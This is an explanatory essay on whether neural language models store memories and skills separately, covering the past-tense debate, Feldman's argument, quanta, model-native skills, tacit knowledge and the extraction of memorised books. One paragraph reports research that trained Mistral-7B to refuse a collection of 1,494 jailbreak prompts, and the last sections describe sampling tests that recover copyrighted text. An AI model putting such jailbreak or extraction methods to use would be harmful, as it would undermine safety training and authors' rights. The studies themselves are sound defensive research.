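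A simplified example shows how one set of weights can handle both the rule and the exception. To follow the rule, output unit 7 needs only a weight of −3 from input 7 and +3 from input 8. To handle the exception, it can also have a weight of +2 from each of inputs 1 and 4. The total for 1-4-7 is then $2+2-3=1$, so unit 7 turns on. For the regular input 1-5-7, the total is $2-3=-1$, so the unit correctly stays off. Without the exception, that total would have been −3, so learning the exception has made a mistake on a regular input more likely.

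One might define the memory of 1-4-7 as the difference between the weights the network needs with that item and the weights it needs without it. This resembles counterfactual memorisation, except that it compares weights instead of performance. In the example, the difference is +2 in the weights from inputs 1 and 4. But if the network had learned only 1-4-7, training would have raised the weights from inputs 1, 4 and 7 equally. Rumelhart and McClelland considered this definition and pointed out that it makes an item's representation "far from invariant", because the representation depends on what else the network has learned.

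Their full network had 460 input and 460 output units, which stood for combinations of sounds. They trained it for 10 rounds on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then for 190 rounds on 420 verbs, most of them regular. For about 20 rounds after they added the new verbs, the network favoured forms like "comed" for the common irregular verbs. It then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. The timing of the "comed" errors depends a lot on the sudden addition of 410 verbs, which Rumelhart and McClelland admit exaggerates what happens to a child.

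The network also had some success with irregular verbs outside its training set. For "cling" it produced "clung" as well as "clinged". A list of memorised exceptions couldn't have supplied "clung", so the network had generalised from the exceptions too. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the weights "do not represent these items in any separable way".

### Pinker and Prince's reply

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, thought memory and skill could be separated, and drew the boundary between irregular and regular verbs. People memorise "went" but produce "walked" by a rule, so the irregular forms are "where grammar leaves off and memory begins". This explains why the ten most common English verbs are all irregular and why rarer ones tend to become regular over the centuries, since people forget forms they seldom hear. It also explains why many irregular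 verbs fall into groups that sound alike, since similar forms are easier to memorise. Regular verbs don't need to be common or to resemble one another, because the rule applies to any verb.

The network had nothing that stood for "any verb". Everything it learned concerned particular sounds, and Pinker and Prince argued that this was why it did badly on new words. It was tested on 72 regular verbs that it hadn't trained on, and for 48 it gave only the correct form. For six, including "jump" and "glare", no answer passed the strength threshold needed to count. For the other 18 it gave at least one wrong form, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". Pinker and Prince counted all 24 as failures. This is a little harsh, since in 12 of the 18 cases the correct form also passed the threshold, but no adult would hesitate between "kid" and "kidded" as the past tense of "kid".

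They also pointed out that the network couldn't distinguish "ring" from "wring", which sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung". This is a fair criticism of the model, but the problem arises because the input contains only sounds. A network that kept rules and exceptions in separate places would have the same problem with that input.

Current language models have no trouble with these verbs, so the failures of a small network from 1986 are no longer a reason to think that networks need a separate rule. But a large network might use the same weights for everything and still carry out a distinct rule at a higher level of description. Pinker and Prince observed that a computer proving theorems is following rules, even though nobody can point to a rule in its circuit diagram. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had "won",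 although the 1986 network's main ideas had spread through the study of language.

### Why rare cases reward memorisation

Vitaly Feldman gave another reason in 2020 to expect memory and skill to go together. On some kinds of data, a learner can't generalise well without memorising.

Suppose half of the questions a model will face follow common patterns, and the other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare facts, none of which helps to predict the others. In a training set of 10,000 questions drawn in the same way, about 3,030 of the rare facts will occur exactly once. These facts will account for about 15 per cent of future questions. A model that retains nothing from examples that occur only once in training will get those questions wrong.

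A learner can't tell in advance whether an example that appears only once is an outlier that will never recur or the first instance of a rare but real kind. Memorising an outlier usually does little harm, but ignoring the first instance of a rare kind lowers accuracy on later examples of it. Feldman proved for classification tasks that when data contain many such rare kinds, a learner has to fit these single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

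Feldman's argument explains well why training produces models that memorise, but it doesn't show that memory and skill are the same thing, or that nobody can tell them apart. His definition of memorisation compares a learner's performance with and without an example in its training data, so his argument depends on the distinction. The argument also applies only to cases that general patterns can't predict, such as capital cities. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help a model name the capital of Mongolia. The argument doesn't apply to sums, because a model that can add doesn't have to remember each answer.

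### Skill as a stored program

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, took the more radical view that even adding is a kind of memory. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview *Francois Chollet*, he said that language models have a "bank of solution programs" and that what looks like reasoning is "program fetching". In his account, a model recognises the type of problem, retrieves a suitable program and fills in the new values. He said the same of people: "if you learn to add numbers you're memorizing an algorithm."

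He distinguished memory from "intelligence", a word he reserved for the ability to put together a new program for an unfamiliar problem, and said that models of the time had almost none of it. His evidence included ARC, a set of small visual puzzles that he had designed so that memorised solutions would not help. He also said that models could decode messages in which each letter had moved three or five places along the alphabet, both common in online examples, but failed when it had moved nine. A model that had learned the general method should have been able to decode a shift of nine just as well.

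Patel objected to Chollet's use of "memorisation", since we say that a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, not memorised it. Patel also mentioned Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet answered that it had probably found a suitable template in its vast training data. But he could explain any success this way unless he specified beforehand which tasks no template covers.

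Their most useful exchange was about "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, starts answering new ones correctly. Patel took this as evidence that networks can move from memory to skill. Chollet replied that the network begins with a table of inputs and outputs and gradually simplifies it, which he called "memorization plus regularization". Patel asked whether that wasn't just generalisation, and Chollet agreed that it led to generalisation. On this point, they seem to have disagreed mainly about terminology.

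Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if they could adapt to many tasks that were truly new relative to their training data. His doubts are now out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on a set of unpublished ARC puzzles, though it had trained on published ones and used an enormous amount of computing. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Because these puzzles and problems were new to the models, they can't simply have been solved by retrieving finished solutions from the training data.

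Chollet could still say that such results come from combining known techniques, and he allowed in 2024 that interpolation between known things can be creative. He also thought that future systems would have to combine learned intuition with a search through possible solutions, and long attempts at a proof somewhat resemble that combination. But if solving an unfamiliar problem in this way counts as retrieval, then human mathematicians are retrieving too, and the claim is no longer specific to language models.

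His conceptual claim about ordinary skills doesn't depend on the prediction, and it is correct. A procedure for adding must be stored somewhere if the model is to use it again. But everything else in the weights is stored too, so Chollet's use of "memory", like Zhang and colleagues' broad definition, excludes almost nothing. It also doesn't distinguish a stored table of answers from a stored procedure, and we want to know which of them a model has. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, points out that someone who has memorised every sum of numbers below ten must either grasp the logic of addition or memorise more to add larger numbers. A table of all 8,100 two-digit sums is useless for 136 + 59. A procedure for carrying needs only the 100 sums of single digits, and it can add any of the $8.1\times10^{19}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers.

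### Whether GPT-2 learns classes before verbs

If items and rules were separate, a model might learn one before the other. Linguists have long argued about which children learn first. Some think children begin by storing particular phrases and only gradually extract patterns from them, while others think children form general categories early. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the order in GPT-2 small, using copies of the model saved at 450 points in training.

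They compared 35 "dative" verbs, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but different nouns tend to follow: people give things to the public and go to the airport. For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next token over many real sentences. They then measured the difference between two verbs' average predictions, $P$ and $Q$, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

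$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big[H(P)+H(Q)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. Jian and Manning took the model to have learned a class once its verbs were significantly closer to one another than to verbs in the other class. They took it to have begun learning individual verbs once verbs within the same class started to diverge.

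The classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within them began to diverge. For another pair of classes, represented by "speak" and "spray", the two changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a simple memoriser that counted the words occurring with each verb, and in it the differences between individual verbs appeared first. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards learning abstractions.

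Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a memoriser can produce either order. Their simulated learners keep a separate tally for each verb, and nothing they learn about one verb affects another. If a learner has seen $n$ words after verb $v$, and $c_t$ of them were the word $t$, it estimates the probability of $t$ as

$$\hat P_v(t)=\frac{c_t+k}{n+kV}.$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, which they set at 1,000. The number $k$ works like $k$ imaginary sightings of every word before the real ones begin, so a learner with a larger $k$ changes its estimates less after each observation.

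Suppose the learner has seen one word after "give" and a different word after "sell". With $k=0.01$, the estimated probability of the word seen after each verb rises from 0.1 to about 9 per cent, and the divergence between the two verbs is about 0.059. With $k=1$, the probability rises only to 0.2 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.00017. In the simulations, verbs count as diverging within a class once their average divergence passes 0.01. The sensitive learner therefore passes this threshold almost at once, while the insensitive one remains far below it. The test for classes requires only that divergences between classes tend to be larger than those within them, which can be true even when all of them are tiny.

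Houghton and Kapatsinski ran the learners on 108 kinds of artificial data, 50 times each. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result.

| $k$ | Classes first | Verbs first | Same time | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

A learner whose estimates moved smoothly towards the truth, unaffected by single observations, showed classes first in 85 per cent of runs. None of these learners represents classes, so this order alone is not evidence that a learner does.

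The memoriser that Jian and Manning used for comparison had $k=0.5$, which in these simulations produced each order about equally often. The values don't transfer directly, because the simulations used a much smaller vocabulary and made-up verbs. But the result means that one memoriser at one setting can't represent memorisers in general.

Jian and Manning's second piece of evidence came from following the probabilities of four nouns, including "public" and "airport", during training. They found that a typical noun's probability rose and fell together across the verbs of its class until fairly late in training. Houghton and Kapatsinski didn't simulate this test. An insensitive memoriser might well pass it too, since verbs of the same class are followed by many of the same nouns.

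None of this makes it likely that GPT-2 is a pure memoriser. It uses the same weights for different verbs, so what it learns about "give" can affect how it handles "sell". Houghton and Kapatsinski cite evidence that transformers balance what they have seen of a word against the average for similar words, which would make them insensitive to single observations. But they say that this pooling need not count as abstraction either. This is surprising because their memorisers lacked pooling across verbs, and if such pooling isn't abstraction, it is hard to know what evidence of abstraction would look like.

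They also suggest, more ambitiously, that the question itself may be ill-defined. Learning how people use "give" is, in part, learning what it shares with "sell" and what distinguishes both from "go". Knowledge of the verb therefore already includes knowledge of the class, and there may be "no clean seam between the two". This is plausible for the learner's representations, but it isn't true of the data in their simulations, where they decided in advance which words would follow every verb, which would follow one class and which would follow a single verb. Someone who knows how the data were generated can separate class-level patterns from verb-specific ones precisely, even if the learner doesn't represent them separately.

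### When the true grammar is known

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language of 60 words, ten in each of six categories called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence has one word from each of A to E, in that order, with a U word either before or after them. They trained small transformers on half of the two million possible sentences and kept some of the others for testing.

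A model that knows nothing gives every word a probability of 1/60, so a sentence takes $6\log_2 60\approx35.44$ bits to encode. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training set, gives each of the two million sentences the same probability. It needs

$$\log_2(2\times10^6)\approx20.93\ \text{bits}.$$

The difference, 14.51 bits, is the most that knowledge of the grammar can save on an average sentence. If a model saves more than this on its training sentences, it must have learned something about which sentences were in the training set. A model that had memorised the whole training set and gave no probability to anything else would still need $\log_2 10^6\approx19.93$ bits per sentence, so memory can save at most one more bit on average.

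Early in training, the loss on training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three models. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the two larger models, the loss on training sentences later fell below it while the loss on new sentences rose again, and the effect was strongest in the largest model. By the end, almost every training sentence that Wang and colleagues sampled from the largest model had a lower loss than almost every new one. They trained the models for a million steps, or 128 passes over the data, and used none of the common methods for discouraging memorisation. The experiment therefore shows what small models can do under conditions that favour memorisation, and ordinary training may produce a weaker effect.

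A model that beats the baseline must have memorised something, but one that doesn't may still remember many sentences, because an imperfect grasp of the grammar can keep its average above 20.93 bits. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar sentences can also reveal memory, even before the model has mastered the grammar.

A companion experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that items and rules compete for the same weights. In a second invented language, words of type M always came before words of type N, and P words before Q words. The researchers gave models artificial input vectors between the average M word and the average P word. Early in training, vectors closer to the M words led the models to predict N words. In the largest model this pattern later broke down, and even a vector at the centre of the M words no longer led to N words, although real M words usually still did.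 The model had kept its knowledge of particular words but lost the general structure around them.

### Text without a known grammar

No one knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers who study real text have to use another model as the reference, and the result depends on which model they choose. The example passage of 50 tokens came to about 108 memorised bits because the reference model gave each token a probability of 0.2. If a better reference gives each token 0.3, the figure falls to 79 bits, and at 0.5 it falls to 42. One of the possible references was correct for the invented language, but there is no agreed way to tell which is correct for English.

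More data and better reference models would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't settle what belongs in the reference. For Pinker and Prince, "went" is a typical case of memory because no rule produces it. Wang and colleagues' method would count it as generalisation, because a perfect model of English would predict it without having seen any particular training text. The method would also count the fact that Paris is the capital of France as generalisation, if the reference is supposed to capture what people generally write. Pinker and Prince separate what a rule can produce from what a learner has to store separately, while Wang and colleagues separate what is true of the language as a whole from what is true only of the training set. People who argue about memory and skill often switch between these two distinctions without noticing.

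The second distinction is easiest to defend for text that no general knowledge could predict. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits of information, and any sensible reference model that hasn't seen the number will need about that many bits to encode it. If a trained model can encode the number in two or three bits, the model has memorised it, whichever reference the tester picks. This would still be true if the weights that store the number also help the model to add 36 and 59.

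## The view that the terms should be replaced

If a network stores memories and skills in the same weights, the terms themselves may be the problem. People developed "memory" and "skill" to describe people, and the distinction may not apply to a language model. Some researchers would therefore prefer to take their units of analysis from the model, or define new ones for it, and keep the human terms only where they fit.

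Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tested whether human categories of cognitive skill fit three Llama models. They linked each skill to the question sets that call for it, and each question set to the modules (large blocks of weights) that mattered for it when they pruned the model. They then grouped skills that relied on similar modules. The groups didn't match human categories such as memory, language and social cognition, whichever way they pruned the models. The modules did form groups of their own, each with a distinctive mix of skills.

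That counts against the human categories, but it gives little support to the module groups either. When Bhandari and colleagues trained only the modules associated with particular skills, the weights changed a lot, but accuracy was not clearly better than when they trained the same number of random modules. Training all the modules worked best. Modules are also very large, so smaller units might still match the human terms, or match some better set of categories.

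### Skills as quanta

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "quantum" as a unit that covers both facts and skills. A quantum is an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. Retrieving the capital of France could be one quantum, and carrying the 1 in addition could be another. On this view, which quanta a model has learned matters more than whether we call them memories or skills.

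The theory makes three assumptions. A model has either learned a quantum or not. It learns the most useful quanta first. And the share of predictions that need the $k$-th most useful quantum falls as a power of $k$:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, predictions need the tenth quantum about one twenty-fifth as often as the first. If every missing quantum costs the same amount on the predictions that need it, a model that has learned the first $n$ has an excess loss of

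$$L_n-L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Learning ten times as many quanta then leaves about 40 per cent of the excess loss. If each quantum also takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though a model learns each quantum all at once.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this by training small networks on artificial data with 500 tasks. Each task was to compute whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. Average performance improved smoothly, even though performance on each task improved abruptly.

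This shows that the theory can be true of data made of separate tasks. But when the Pythia models were tested on real text, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. That makes the theory very hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. They say that discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

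Their method for finding quanta is useful even to someone who doubts the theory. For a single prediction, the gradient records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If two predictions use the same module, their gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ should point in similar directions, as measured by

$$\cos\theta_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model had predicted correctly with a probability above 90 per cent, and clustered them by the angles between their gradients. Many of the groups made sense, though not all. Most groups contained predictions of a single token, usually for one recognisable reason. One group contained different tokens predicted for the same reason, as they were all numbers that continued a sequence.

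One could use this method to ask whether 36 + 59 uses the same weights as 47 + 28, without first deciding whether either is a memory. But the examples above come from a run in which the researchers set the number of groups to 400. The theory does not determine this number, and they could equally have chosen 300 or 500. The method also assumes that each token uses only one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues call unrealistic. Across many settings, the group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The agreement is weak, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

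Quanta also do not seem to be independent. In experiments on a synthetic task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that networks sometimes needed a broad range of training data to learn one narrow skill, because that skill depended on others. It also found that skills in trained models are often not perfectly confined to components that researchers could prune. A single list of quanta in order of frequency is therefore too simple, and researchers may not be able to cut out an "indivisible module".

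### Skills taken from a model's activations

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) object that human-made lists of skills give every model the same categories. They argue that a list meant for changing a particular model's behaviour should be grounded in that model's own representations. It should also be compact, without the overlaps found in human-made lists, and its skills should combine to describe complex behaviour. They conclude that the skills should form an orthogonal basis, a set of directions at right angles to one another that together can describe any point in the model's representation space.

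To find one, they ran 50,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems through a model. At each token they joined the activations from all the layers into one vector, which for Llama3-8B has 131,072 entries. They then averaged these vectors over each solution, so that each solution became a single point. Next they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Ten directions or fewer accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation.

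Directions have to be named from examples, so Kang and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the contrast between the solutions that scored highest and lowest on each one. GPT-5 labeled the two ends of the first direction in Llama3-8B "symbolic calculus derivations" and "conceptual discrete reasoning". Each end counts as a skill, so ten directions give twenty skills.

In the last step, the researchers picked a skill to train. They trained the model briefly on 1,000 examples of each skill and noted which gave the best results. These short trials predicted the results of full training fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers then trained the model on the solutions that scored highest for the chosen skill.

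Compared with training on random solutions, the method improved scores by up to 20 per cent on MATH-500, a varied set of problems, and 41 per cent on problems from the AMC competitions. The more relevant comparison is with STAT, a method that selects or writes examples to suit a human-defined list of skills. These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B after training on 10,000 examples, including GSM8K, a set of school problems:

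| Training examples | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| STAT, selected from existing solutions | 31.0 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 |
| STAT, newly written | 59.0 | 85.0 | 25.0 | 56.3 |
| Model-native skills | 60.8 | 84.5 | 28.0 | 57.8 |

The lead over the better version of STAT is 1.4 points on average. The skills may account for little of this lead, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the STAT solutions, while stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the ones that Kang and colleagues used. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of solutions could matter as much as the choice of skills. In a separate experiment with Llama3-8B, training on the problems that another model rated hardest gave an average of 43.8, compared with 45.1 for the best model-native skill and 40.7 for random examples.

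### Whether the basis finds skills or imposes them

Principal component analysis returns perpendicular directions for any data, so Kang and colleagues are right that redundancy "cannot arise by construction". For the same reason, the lack of redundancy is not evidence about the model.

Suppose a model represents the amount of calculus in a solution along one direction and the amount of algebra along another, at 60 degrees to the first, and that the two amounts vary independently and equally. Principal component analysis will describe the data accurately but find neither direction. Its first component will lie halfway between them, account for 75 per cent of the variation, and separate solutions with a lot of both from solutions with little of either. Its second component will account for the other 25 per cent and contrast calculus with algebra. There is little reason to expect the directions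 for real skills to be perpendicular, since long multiplication, for instance, includes addition.

The result also depends on the texts. Mathematics solutions yield mathematical contrasts, and a collection of poems would yield others. Two models gave different directions on the same 50,000 solutions, which is some evidence for the method. But Kang and colleagues make rather too much of one difference, that symbolic calculus is at the positive end of Llama's first direction and the negative end of Qwen's, because principal component analysis assigns the signs arbitrarily. They also report that skills found in Llama worked about as well for choosing Qwen's training data as Qwen's own, which would make the skills less specific to each model than the word "native" suggests. However, the scores they give for Llama's skills are identical to the ones they give elsewhere for one of Qwen's, so this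 may be an error in the table.

The steering experiments test this more directly, by adding a direction to a Llama model's activations while it solves problems. Without steering, the model solved 71.0 per cent of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of eight attempts. Pushing it towards symbolic calculus raised this to as much as 75.8 per cent, and pushing it the opposite way raised it to as much as 74.2 per cent. The direction clearly affects how the model works, but it is hard to see it as a skill if pushing the model either way helps.

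The names given to skills may also be inaccurate. The skill that helped Llama most in training was one GPT-5 had labelled "speculative, ad hoc reasoning". Seeing a lot of speculation may help a model, or those solutions may have some other useful property that the label doesn't describe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were assigned after the fact and can be coarse.

A bad label matters because the people who ask about a model's skills can rarely use anything else. A school wants to know whether it can rely on a model to teach fractions, and a court may want to know whether a novel is in the weights. Neither can use an answer about the negative end of the eighth component. Kang and colleagues grant that human-defined skills "remain useful interfaces for people" and limit their claim to interventions, such as choosing data and steering. For those purposes, a unit that nobody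 can translate is acceptable if it works. For other purposes, someone has to show how the new term relates to the old question. When mineralogists divided jade into jadeite and nephrite, jewellers could still follow the distinction because they could have a stone tested to find out which it was.

Sometimes the new units show that a human classification is unhelpful. Kang and colleagues collected 1,494 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, from 32 papers. People sort these prompts by technique, such as role-play or obfuscation, but prompts from different families often produced very similar activations. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to refuse 100 of the jailbreaks, chosen to be as far apart as possible in a space of 25 principal components. The model then refused 498 of 2,000 new attacks, compared with 461 when they chose the 100 at random. The gain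 is modest, and they did not compare their choice with one spread evenly over the human categories.

### One cause behind many answers

Philosophers have tended to keep familiar words and specify what in the network would justify them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the term "tacit knowledge" as Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies placed it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement, as a database might look up "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever produces them. It has tacit knowledge if a single internal structure, a "causal common factor", helps to produce all the answers that fit the rule.

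An intervention can show whether a model uses a common factor for every wording of a question or has memorised each wording with its own answer. If someone alters the common factor for the capital of France so that it leads to Berlin, the model should answer "Berlin" to every wording of the question and still get the capital of Italy right. If the model had memorised each pair separately, altering one would not change its answers to the other wordings.

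Davies's condition handles arithmetic better than Harding and Sharadin's test, under which a model has the skill of two-digit addition even if it has stored all 8,100 answers. No single entry in such a table helps to produce the answers to both 36 + 59 and 47 + 28, so the table merely conforms to the rules of addition, whereas a procedure for carrying is a common factor in producing both answers. But the condition always applies relative to some pattern. If "36 + 59" and "the sum of 36 and 59" lead to the same entry, the model has tacit knowledge of that one sum but not of addition. Asking whether a model knows how to add therefore means asking which of its answers share a cause, and it may be only some of them.

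Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify. He thought that a network could treat inputs with the same meaning alike only if they shared some identical property, but a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similarity is enough, because a language model gives related inputs nearby vectors and so tends to process them in the same way. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because how close the vectors must be depends on the pattern. The vectors for "36 + 59" and "36 + 58" are presumably close together too, yet a model that adds has to tell them apart.

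Budding cites as evidence experiments in which researchers edited a fact in GPT-J, an early language model. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts intact. Budding calls this evidence preliminary because some edits did not carry over and others altered unrelated facts.

The account also deals with part of the translation problem. Budding doesn't require that the common factor be describable in everyday words, and allows that some internal structures may only make sense in a technical vocabulary. The pattern of answers, however, can be described in everyday words. Anyone can understand the claim that one structure lies behind everything a model writes about the capital of France, even if the structure has no ordinary name.

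### Grades of understanding and human standards

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three grades of understanding, whereas people usually treat it as a yes-or-no question. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways of referring to a thing through one internal feature. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and when the researchers raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for example by linking Paris to France as its capital. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact circuit that produces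 them, such as one that implements a general method of addition.

Reciting a passage falls below all three grades. The ranking helps organize the examples, but it refines the old distinction more than it replaces it, because the step from the second grade to the third is roughly the step from memory to skill. The ranking can also mislead, because someone who remembers the capitals of Europe one by one hasn't missed a principle that would generate them.

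Beckmann and Queloz's claim that the grades coexist is more disruptive. In their view, higher mechanisms don't replace the lower ones, and a model may use several quite different mechanisms in parallel on one task, which they regard as a departure from human thought. The difference may be one of degree, since people also know some sums by heart and work out others. But if a stored answer and a general method both push a model towards 95, the question "Did it remember or calculate?" has no single correct answer. One can still ask how much each contributed and what the model would have written without it.

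The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two ways of holding models to human standards. The first is to treat a failure as proof of incompetence when something incidental, such as an awkward question format, may have caused it. The second, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model is really competent at a task merely because people do the task differently. If a model gets the answer 95 by a method that no child learns at school, that alone is no reason to deny that it can add. An unfamiliar method is not evidence that it can add either, since looking up sums in a table of 8,100 answers is also different from how people add.

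## Whether a memorised text is in the weights or in the prompt

When a model repeats a passage word for word, people agree on what it produced but disagree about whether the text was already in the weights. If it was, the model itself may be a copy of the text, which matters a great deal to authors and to companies that distribute models. If the weights hold only statistics about language and the prompt supplies the rest of the information needed to reproduce the passage, the person who typed the prompt is responsible for any copying.

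In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over outputs in which GPT-4, given the opening of a *Times* article, continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called this misuse and suggested that the newspaper had told the model to regurgitate or had picked its examples from many attempts. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) recounts how the economist Tyler Cowen joked that the *Times* might as well sue a toothpick company. With the right "prompt", he argued, anyone could find today's lead article in a toothpick by measuring it in exactly the right unit, converting the length to binary and translating the result into English.

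### What the toothpick leaves out

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They argue mostly by elimination that the text is in the weights. When a model is given part of an article and outputs the rest, the rest isn't in the prompt, and the model is "not a magical portal" to some other source. Memorisation therefore happens during training, and the output is only a sign that it has happened. If a developer adds a filter that blocks the output, the text is still in the model.

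They also reject the idea that a model is a neutral tool like a video recorder, which copies any film equally well. A model that has memorised one article is far better at producing that article than at producing most others.

In their definition, "possible to reconstruct" has to exclude methods that supply the text themselves. Otherwise a toothpick would qualify too, because its length in some unit is a number that encodes the article. Measuring a toothpick to the nearest atom's width gives about 29 bits of information, just under four characters of ordinary computer text. The rest of the article would have to come from the choice of unit, so whoever chose the unit would already need to have the article.

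The same accounting works for a model. Suppose a model produces a particular 50-token passage once in a thousand tries. A user who recognises the passage among the thousand outputs contributes about ten bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. If a model that had never seen the passage would need 116 bits to encode it, as in the earlier example, the user has supplied less than a tenth of the information.

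The prompt supplies information too. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the *Times* used prompts ranging from one sentence to several paragraphs. Researchers can check how much a prompt contributes by comparing the information in it with the information in the output, and by testing whether a model that didn't train on the text does as well with the same prompt.

### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran such tests on whole books. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. They chose half of the books at random and half by hand, including popular novels and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Pythia, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Phi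 families.

For each book, they moved a 100-token window through the text, ten characters at a time. In each window they applied the sampling test of Hayes and colleagues, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

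Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3 were extractable. But the same model had memorised effectively all of *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3 per cent. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for the *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

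| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

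All three models had trained on Books3, so a book can be in the training data without being in the model. Model size doesn't explain all the differences. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, though nobody outside those companies knows whether their models trained on the whole book.

### The same prompts without the training

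In these tests the prompt is as long as the output, so comparing their lengths can't show whether the memorised text was in the weights or in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran two controls.

In one test, they used the same model with a different book, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which came out in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting Llama 3.1's training data. Even with prompts of 800 tokens, they could extract only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The other suffixes, about 62,000 of them, all had probabilities below $10^{-15}$. With prompts of the same length, the coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which was in the training data, was nearly 80 per cent. Encoding an extracted suffix with the model takes at most about 10 bits, while encoding even the most predictable of the new novel's other suffixes takes more than 49.

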